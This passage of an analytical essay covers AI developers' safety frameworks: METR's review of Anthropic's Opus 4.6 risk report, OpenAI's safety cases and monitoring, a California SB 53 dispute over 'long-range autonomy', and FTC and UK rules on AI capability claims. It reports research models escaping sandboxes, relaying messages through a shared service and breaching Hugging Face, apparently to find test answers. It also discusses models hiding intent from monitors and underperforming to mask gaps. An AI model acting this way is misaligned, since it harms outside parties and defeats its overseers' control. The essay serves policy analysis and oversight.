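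METR raised other problems with the survey. Staff could see from its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. In the key table, Anthropic asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which could have nudged people towards a lower answer. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had seen summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Because of its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. The staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

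METR's most important objection, which concerned step 1, was that AI could bring the same dangers as fully automated research without meeting the test of full automation. Suppose AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people chose only the overall direction of the research. The model would not have fully automated research, but progress could still become much faster.

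METR assessed five of the Risk Report's main claims separately. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The only claim it was uncertain about was that the first was enough to establish the second. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

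The review also had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR delivered the final versions on 27 April, more than two months after the model's release. By then, public use had supplied much of the evidence the safety argument needed, but people deciding whether to release a model can't wait for that evidence.

Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than its previous one, so that its safeguards would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of ability. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, and gave METR (2026) an unredacted version to review separately. The judgement about entry-level researchers therefore affected Anthropic's conduct less than the policy's wording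 implied.

### Job titles as thresholds

OpenAI also uses a job as a yardstick. Its High level for AI self-improvement is equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI ruled out that level for GPT-5.3-Codex but not for GPT-6.2 Astra. "Mid-career" sounds like a higher bar than "entry-level", but the titles alone don't show which company's threshold is stricter. Anthropic's wording requires a model to do a whole job without help, and a model could match an experienced engineer at most tasks while lacking something every junior employee has, such as the ability to notice that a project has gone wrong.

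A job title has advantages over a benchmark score. A job includes the long, untidy work that short tests leave out, and a model can't memorise it from published questions. People at the company have also watched many colleagues do the job, but outsiders can't easily check the company's judgement because they lack that experience. The job also changes over time. If entry-level researchers now spend most of the day supervising AI agents, replacing one takes different abilities than it did in 2023.

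At both companies, insiders decide whether a model qualifies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and the higher Critical rating also requires them during development. The company can also change the definitions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its safety rules out of date and was rewriting them.

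### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month it released Opus 4.6. Earlier versions relied on if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would add a fixed set of stricter safeguards if a model crossed a threshold. When it announced version 3.0 on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that thresholds set in advance had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly come close to some thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed them.

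Biology was the main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and better models had appeared by the time the studies finished.

For example, the Opus 4.6 system card reports that the model passed the rule-out level on all six of a set of computational biology tasks, the first Anthropic model to do so. In another trial, PhD-level experts used the model to help write a laboratory protocol, and Anthropic counted their critical errors out of a possible 18. An average below 1.8 would have been a warning sign. Anthropic had lowered this threshold from 4.5 after consulting experts, which made it harder for a model to count as dangerous. The participants averaged 6.6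 errors, above both the old and new thresholds, and therefore on the safe side. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged only 5.6 errors, but they had four days instead of three, so Opus 4.6 may have looked weaker only because its users had less time.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the change. Governments had become less interested in AI safety rules, and one company probably could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

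Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has three new elements. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do at each level of capability. It introduces a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic describes its models' abilities, how they could cause harm and the safeguards in place, and assesses the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report.

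In the autumn, Anthropic applied a threshold for automated research to its Mythos models that rests partly on a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is closer to the danger METR described than a threshold based on an entry-level researcher, since AI could double the pace of research without replacing anyone. A staff member getting twice as much done does not prove that the company has reached the threshold, because research also depends on computing power and how long experiments take.

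### Was ambiguity a good reason to change the policy?

Critics of version 3.0 can use Anthropic's account against it. When the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with its cybersecurity ratings. A rule to treat the threshold as crossed unless shown otherwise works even when the word is ambiguous. Anthropic complained that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, but that is no reason to weaken its own commitments. On this view, the change owed more to the cost of the higher safeguards than to the ambiguity. Critics can add that a public goal that a company grades itself on gives outsiders less to enforce than a promise does.

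Defenders can reply that a promise nobody can keep also gives outsiders little. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels mostly undefined. It could have defined them loosely enough to make compliance easy, but said it rejected this option because it would defeat the purpose of the policy. A Risk Report also directly addresses how much danger a model poses with its safeguards in place, which is the question that matters. An if-then rule gives the same answer for a model just above the threshold and one far above it. And because Anthropic explained its reasoning in the first Risk Report, METR could identify the step it doubted. METR would have had much less to review if Anthropic had published only "threshold not crossed".

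The defenders have the better argument on publishing the reasoning, and the critics on precaution. A developer could do both by publishing a full risk assessment and promising specific safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

Risk Reports also depend on someone outside the company reading them critically. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require external review, and that METR-style reviews were pilots. The August 2026 report covered autonomy, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review but had not. He liked that Anthropic's report estimated both the absolute risk and the risk Anthropic adds beyond that from other developers. But he thought it odd to leave out cyberattacks,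 and complained that Anthropic conceded several of his objections without changing its conclusions.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

If developers can no longer show that a model is too weak to cause harm, they have to argue that their safeguards would stop it. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would qualify as safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

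OpenAI's guidelines include ways to catch a bad argument, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A safety case should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. A second member of staff then looks for weaknesses in the case and independently estimates the risk in a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the result, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause the affected runs immediately if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

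In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made safety cases part of how the company handles its most advanced models. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the document, reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

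The evidence varies with the stage of a model's development. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests it for failures such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Before public release, the company reviews warnings its monitors raised during staff use, and outside testers examine the most capable models. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat, but written reasoning provides less assurance as models get better at controlling what they write and at solving problems without it.

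Claims about safeguards are often easier to refute than claims about ability. The claim that a model is "isolated from the internet" is false if one message gets out, while testing whether a model matches an entry-level researcher requires deciding what such a researcher does. On 20 September 2026, a research model sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company could then identify exactly which claim had failed and add two independent barriers.

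A more serious incident in July involved the same mistake that Greenwell and colleagues found in the plan for Europe's airspace. OpenAI had separated its AI agents from one another and from the internet, but they shared an internal service that fetched software packages. A research model used this service to pass messages between agents and get online, and it broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

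OpenAI now uses groups of its strongest models to look for gaps in the isolation. These tests become more demanding as the models improve, whereas Anthropic's automated research tasks became less useful. OpenAI's tests still depend on the models using their full ability, since a model that used less would leave a gap undiscovered and make the isolation look stronger than it was.

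## The dispute over "long-range autonomy" under California's frontier AI law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking a new California law by not following its own safety framework. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The two sides disagreed about whether one safeguard applied to every model rated High for cybersecurity or only to a model that also had "long-range autonomy".

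### How SB 53 turns a developer's words into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that train models above the law's compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

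The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 leaves the developer to set the thresholds and choose the safeguards. A developer can therefore promise very little, but it violates the law if it breaks those promises. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

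The law separately prohibits a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company promises to isolate every model rated High, overlooks one, and announces that it followed its framework. The exception could protect the announcement, but not the failure to isolate the model.

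A September 2025 California Assembly analysis lists this exception among the late amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

### The framework and the note

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists the associated risk and required safeguards for each capability threshold. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". If staff widely use a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, and it is also good at hacking, it might get around the controls meant to contain it.

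In a note near the end of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording of this passage was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. The company said it had meant something narrower.

| | Preparedness Framework | Note in the GPT-5.3-Codex card |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI must have the safeguards | When it deploys a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale | When High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
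| Where long-range autonomy appears | In the description of the risk | In the condition for the safeguards |

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that the High rating required the safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reach the same conclusion in the Midas Project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher).

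OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had finished the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy.

### Which reading fits the text?

The phrase "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's note comes from the framework's description of the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass sandboxing or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. If the safeguards exist only to deal with that danger, it makes sense to require them only for models that could cause it.

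Another table in the framework gives OpenAI some further support. It lists long-range autonomy as a capability that needs more research, and suggests a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response for any model that is also High in a tracked category. This would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating there already triggered the safeguards. It would still matter for biology, because the High entry for biological and chemical capability contains no safeguard against misalignment.

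The critics can point to the safeguard's wording, which sets one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and doesn't mention autonomy. They can also cite an appendix to the framework, where OpenAI lists five claims it could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement altogether, OpenAI would not have needed to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. The appendix specifies that the evidence for this claim is evaluations of long-range autonomy that show the model cannot act on its own in the way the company fears.

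OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible, but the critics' reading fits the published framework better. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the intended meaning or the published wording should prevail. Its purpose favours the wording, since the public can't check what the drafters had in mind.

Calling the wording "ambiguous" may also have helped OpenAI legally, because a company that clarifies an unclear sentence has arguably not changed its framework. If the note instead added a new condition, it was probably a material change, and OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework and justify the change. In the card, OpenAI promised only to make its meaning more explicit in future versions.

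### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed a reason to think that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI admitted in the card that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability. It had relied on proxy evaluations and named TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that AI agents complete by typing commands. The company's spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

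The same card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI says the model can take on "long-running tasks" that involve research and complex execution, and concludes from the simulated network attacks that it has "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testers saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But in tests by the security company Irregular, the model often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it.

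A model that can work all night on a programming task that a person chose and will check in the morning may still be unable to plan and complete an attack alone. The term "long-running" in the sales language therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about "long-range" autonomy. The Midas Project objected more specifically that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

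The High rating creates a bigger problem for OpenAI. The company could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyberattacks, and a model that can do that comes close to meeting the definition of long-range autonomy. The main difference is that long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

OpenAI could consistently say that it couldn't rule out automated attacks and had no evidence of long-range autonomy. But it treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as a reason to add safeguards against misuse, and doubt about the model's autonomy as a reason to conclude that it did not need the safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI had applied its precautionary rule to autonomy too, it would also have needed the safeguards against misalignment.

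OpenAI could not easily argue that it had met the requirement anyway. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months and thought the results suggested that the models had a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring system reviewed activity only after it happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

### What the Attorney General would have to prove

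A claim that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework would depend mainly on what the framework required and whether the company had deployed the model internally on a large scale. Good faith would not be a defence, although it might affect the penalty.

A claim that OpenAI misled the public would be harder to win, because the company disclosed its interpretation and the weakness of its tests. The best evidence for such a claim is in the card's introduction, where OpenAI writes that it is treating the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only that page could assume this meant all the safeguards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also posted that the model "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), although OpenAI describes the rating in the card as a precaution. His post would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that a precautionary rating did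 not count.

In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 did not allow the Midas Project to take the question to court itself. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a developer releases a model.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, when the models broke out of their sandbox and breached Hugging Face. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and were apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had instructed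 them to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

The founder of the Midas Project said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Reports differ on whether the models acted for hours or days, but OpenAI's definition doesn't set a minimum time. The test is whether a model can complete enough of an attack without human direction, and these models had done so against a real company. The breach doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex, a much earlier model, could have done the same.

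OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. If the model also had long-range autonomy, then under OpenAI's own interpretation from February, large-scale internal deployment required safeguards against misalignment. The company could still argue that a test is not a large-scale deployment. Its precautions were harder to defend. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

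### Was the "Critical" threshold met?

Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. At that level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools, it finds previously unknown flaws and develops working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.
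- Given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a novel attack strategy against well-defended targets from start to finish.

Calvin told Nolan it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the threshold. The Midas Project's founder thought a plain reading led to the same answer, but that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The models had exploited previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI might also require them to exploit more severe ones, such as a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

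The phrase can mean that a model must succeed at every level of severity, or that severity doesn't matter. The first reading is more natural, and the framework's description of the risk, which refers to exploits for "all software", supports it. Under that reading, one breach could hardly prove that a model was Critical. The terms "many" and "critical systems" raise similar difficulties, because the models had breached one outside company.

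But the breach couldn't show that the models were below the threshold either. The models used the flaws that served their purpose and didn't need to show what else they could do. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound.

The severity phrase is also irrelevant to the other route to Critical, a novel attack. Someone had told the models to hack, but they chose to target Hugging Face themselves. Whether their strategy was "novel" and Hugging Face was a "hardened" target is borderline, and the framework has no test for either word.

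OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had reached Critical. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* summarised the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The summary omits the framework's phrase "of all severity levels" and its reference to critical systems. If those words add nothing to the threshold, most of the doubt in July about severity disappears; otherwise, the summary describes a lower bar than the framework does.

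### Why OpenAI did not have to report the breach

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to AGORA, the term covers four kinds of event. Two require death or bodily injury, either after unauthorised access to a model's weights or after a loss of control. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, to which the law's very high thresholds for casualties and damage apply. The breach of Hugging Face does not seem to fit any of these three.

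The last kind requires no injury and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes this behavior only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the exclusion expressly covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A better reason for not reporting the breach is that escaping from an isolated environment doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. "Deceptive" is another capability word that the statute doesn't define.

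The gap was partly deliberate. The California Assembly analysis records that late amendments limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm.

### Why one report calls the framework binding and another voluntary

In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as "now legally binding under California law", but in July called the same Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment "rather than a legal requirement". The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had published a different document for legal purposes between those dates.

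This was the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May. The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The two documents differ on most of the disputed points:

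| Point | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cybersecurity level | Critical, including exploits "of all severity levels" | Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Consequence of reaching it | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; OpenAI will not release a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Long-range autonomy | A named capability with a definition | No use of the term; largely "exploratory" tiers for loss of control describe sustained autonomous work |
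| Large-scale internal deployment at the High level | Safeguards against misalignment | No equivalent requirement; the document covers internal models only "in some cases" |

OpenAI therefore kept the doubtful phrase about severity in its legal document but left out the halt and the safeguard that had caused the February dispute. SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a less demanding framework. Anthropic had done something similar before the law took effect. Gallagher describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers that carry no binding safeguards.

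SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. OpenAI could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework, even if failing to follow it was no longer a violation, so calling the framework "voluntary" is still not quite right. The new document would not necessarily settle the February dispute either. In its reply to Nolan, OpenAI addressed what the Preparedness Framework meant and did not deny that it was binding at the time.

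### OpenAI's proposals and later changes

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

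This wording would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to decide whether a model was autonomous or Critical. It may be too narrow in other cases. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, it reported that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. That escape would not clearly count unless it could have compromised someone else's confidential information. The reported proposals also do not address who decides what an ambiguous framework means.

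Calvin welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release, but found the company's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if lawmakers extended the rules to them, but also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). With California's legislative session nearly over, The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

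OpenAI had more control over its own rules. Three days before it made the proposals, it announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework and made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. Constantin reports that the system checks every token, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and requires about 20% more computing. In February, OpenAI had treated safeguards for internal use as depending on an ability it could not reliably test. The new rule depends on how a model compares with Sol, which is easier for the company to judge.

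In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a process for resolving disputes. The assessors could give OpenAI a second opinion on whether a model has long-range autonomy, but SB 53 gives them no power to decide what OpenAI's framework requires.

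## How advertising law and the FTC treat AI capability claims

US advertising law starts with what a reasonable buyer would take an advertiser's words to mean. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, the company replied that they had misunderstood what it meant, but an advertiser could not rely on that reply. The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices and does not mention AI, so the FTC judges claims about chatbots by the method it developed for products such as mouthwash, encyclopedias and diet pills.

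### The FTC's four questions

The FTC (1983) described its approach to deception in a letter to Congress, and the FTC (1984) followed with a policy on evidence. Together they give four questions to ask about an advertisement:

1. What does it convey to a reasonable consumer?
2. Is that an objective claim, or is it puffery, meaning praise too general or exaggerated for a reasonable buyer to treat as fact?
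3. Is the claim material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do?
4. Did the advertiser hold adequate evidence before the advertisement ran?

The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement makes on a reasonable member of its intended audience. Sellers aren't responsible for every odd misunderstanding. For example, a baker in Ohio can sell "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark. But if an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

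This rule applies directly to what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting, using a redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning. A company that advertises a "reasoning model" to the public can't defend the claim with the engineers' definition if reasonable buyers also take the word to mean sound thinking. The same word would be safer in an advertisement aimed at programmers, because the FTC takes a specialist audience's knowledge into account.

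Accurate text elsewhere may not cure a false headline, since many people read only the headline. A company can also break the law by misleading a buyer at first contact, even if the buyer later learns the truth. A caveat in a 200-page system card would therefore be a weak defence for a misleading launch page.

The FTC generally does not act against puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, or against subjective claims about things like taste. Whether a word is puffery can depend on the rest of the advertisement. One company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the advertisement also made grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, and "miracle" would make people more likely to believe them. Courts use a similar idea of puffery in lawsuits by investors, who may read the same words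 differently from consumers.

The third question is usually easy for the FTC, which presumes that a claim is material if it is express or concerns health, safety or a product's central characteristics. In other cases the FTC may need evidence, such as a reliable survey or a higher price than that of a comparable product without the advertised feature. It only has to show that the advertisement was likely to deceive people, not that it deceived anyone.

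An advertiser must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. This evidence is called substantiation, and the usual requirement is a "reasonable basis". How much evidence that takes depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. For example, a claim that an AI system finds weapons needs better evidence than a claim that it sorts holiday photographs.

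A company that advertises a claim first and tests it later has still broken the law, even if the test succeeds. The FTC may consider the later result when it decides whether to bring a case, judges the evidence the company already had, or writes an order. When METR reviewed Anthropic's safety argument for Claude Opus 4.6, months of public use made up for a weak staff survey, but an advertiser can't count on later evidence to make up for weak evidence at the time of the claim.

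The FTC can charge a company with making a false claim or with making a claim it had no reasonable basis for. The second charge suits contested words because the FTC doesn't need to find out whether the product works. It has to establish what buyers would take a word like "reasons" to mean and whether the seller had evidence for that, but it doesn't have to settle whether the model "really" reasons. The advertiser therefore needs to have evidence, whereas a developer that reports "no evidence of" a jailbreak leaves it to doubters to find one.

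### Why "tests show" raises the bar

Advertisers need only a reasonable basis for a claim unless they mention evidence. If they write "tests prove" or "studies show", they must have at least the level of evidence they say they have. The buyer is then relying on two claims, that the product performs well and that somebody has proved it, and the second can be false even if the first is true.

Suppose a company has good engineering reasons to think its tax software rarely makes arithmetic errors, but has never tested it. The company might have a reasonable basis for saying that the software rarely makes such errors, but saying that tests prove this would be false, no matter how good the software is.

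An advertisement can also imply more proof than it literally states. An older FTC guide for industry, *Dietary Supplements*, gives the example of an ad claiming that "university studies prove" a mineral supplement improves athletic performance. The seller needs university studies, and the phrase probably also implies that the studies used sound methods. By the same reasoning, "tests show that our model gives reliable tax advice" implies that somebody tested the model's tax advice on questions it had not seen in training, and on enough of them to be informative. Much less would count as testing under ISO's broad definition, but few taxpayers know that definition, so it is weak evidence of how they would understand the claim.

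### Three phrases on one product page

A hypothetical company sells a model as a tax adviser after testing it on one mathematics benchmark, where it scored 98%. The company wants to put "AI-powered", "reasons like an expert" and "98% accurate in tests" on its product page.

"AI-powered" conveys at least that the product uses AI. This is an objective claim that the FTC would presume to be material, and the company can support it by pointing to the model. The claim would be false if staff wrote all the answers. Cases between these two are borderline because buyers have no agreed definition of AI. For example, a bank might tell a European regulator that its regression formula for loans does not "infer" and so falls outside the AI Act, while telling customers that the same formula is AI-powered. Both statements could be defensible, since the first depends on a statute and the second on what customers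 understand, but the bank would find it awkward to explain them together.

A company's poor testing doesn't matter if its page says only "AI-powered", because that is not a claim about quality. The testing does matter if the page says "AI-powered, so you get a bigger refund", which is a claim about results.

"Reasons like an expert" is much harder to classify. It might be puffery when used to praise a general chatbot. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, classifies the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery because it is aspirational and nobody could prove it false. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021.

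On a page selling tax advice, however, the obvious comparison is with an accountant. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the advice is about as good as an accountant's, especially if the page also says "no accountant needed". The claim would then concern the product's central purpose. The company has only a mathematics score, but it would need evidence comparing the model's tax advice with that of qualified people.

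The claim "98% accurate in tests" is objective and literally true, since the model scored 98% in a test. But someone shopping for a tax adviser would reasonably take it to mean that 98% of the model's tax answers were right, and the company has no evidence of that.

Even a proper test of tax questions could be disputed. If the page implied that customers could rely on the product every time, the company would need a score for consistency, like the 86% in Google's exam of easy questions, not just a score for single answers. The number of questions also matters, because a model that gets 49 out of 50 right scores 98%, but its true rate on such questions could be as low as about 89%.

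### General and specific claims in British advertisements

Advertisers of ordinary consumer goods seem to prefer the vaguest of these phrases. For *'AI' as a Marketing Term* (2024), the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the UK, studied how companies used the term "AI" between July and September 2024. Its AI-based monitoring system collected about 16,000 different paid online advertisements. Of these, 68% were for products sold to other businesses, such as accounting software, and 13% were for new kinds of product built around AI, such as chatbots and image generators.

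The ASA looked more closely at the 9% that advertised established consumer products, about 1,500 advertisements from 175 companies. About 70% of the claims in these advertisements were general, such as "AI phone" or "AI-powered", and did not explain why the AI should matter to a buyer. The other 30% described something the AI did, such as translating phone calls live.

The 70% figure doesn't apply to AI advertising as a whole. The ASA found that advertisements for products built around AI tended to be more specific, and one promised "Speak like an English native in 30 days". The study counted and classified claims but didn't check whether they were true. Its findings may explain why regulators rarely challenge the most common claims, such as "AI phone", which are easy to substantiate because they promise so little.

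The ASA warned advertisers not to claim AI features that a product lacks or exaggerate what its AI can do. Advertisers also need good evidence before they claim that an AI product does something better than one without AI.

In August 2026 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) published guidance on advertisements for AI assistants, *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*. The ASA may treat claims about productivity as puffery or as subjective because the idea is so vague. It had already accepted a car insurer's claim that its policy "really solves your problems" as puffery. An advertiser who claims that an assistant can calculate the nutrients in a meal from a photograph would need evidence that the assistant does this accurately. The ASA also advises advertisers not to imply that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist.

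The FTC and the ASA therefore treat these claims in much the same way. A company takes little risk in saying that its assistant makes life easier, but it needs proof if it says the assistant can do a task that somebody could check.

### FTC cases by the word at issue

The FTC has brought several cases over what companies said their AI could do. Many ended in settlements, so the table gives the FTC's allegations rather than court findings.

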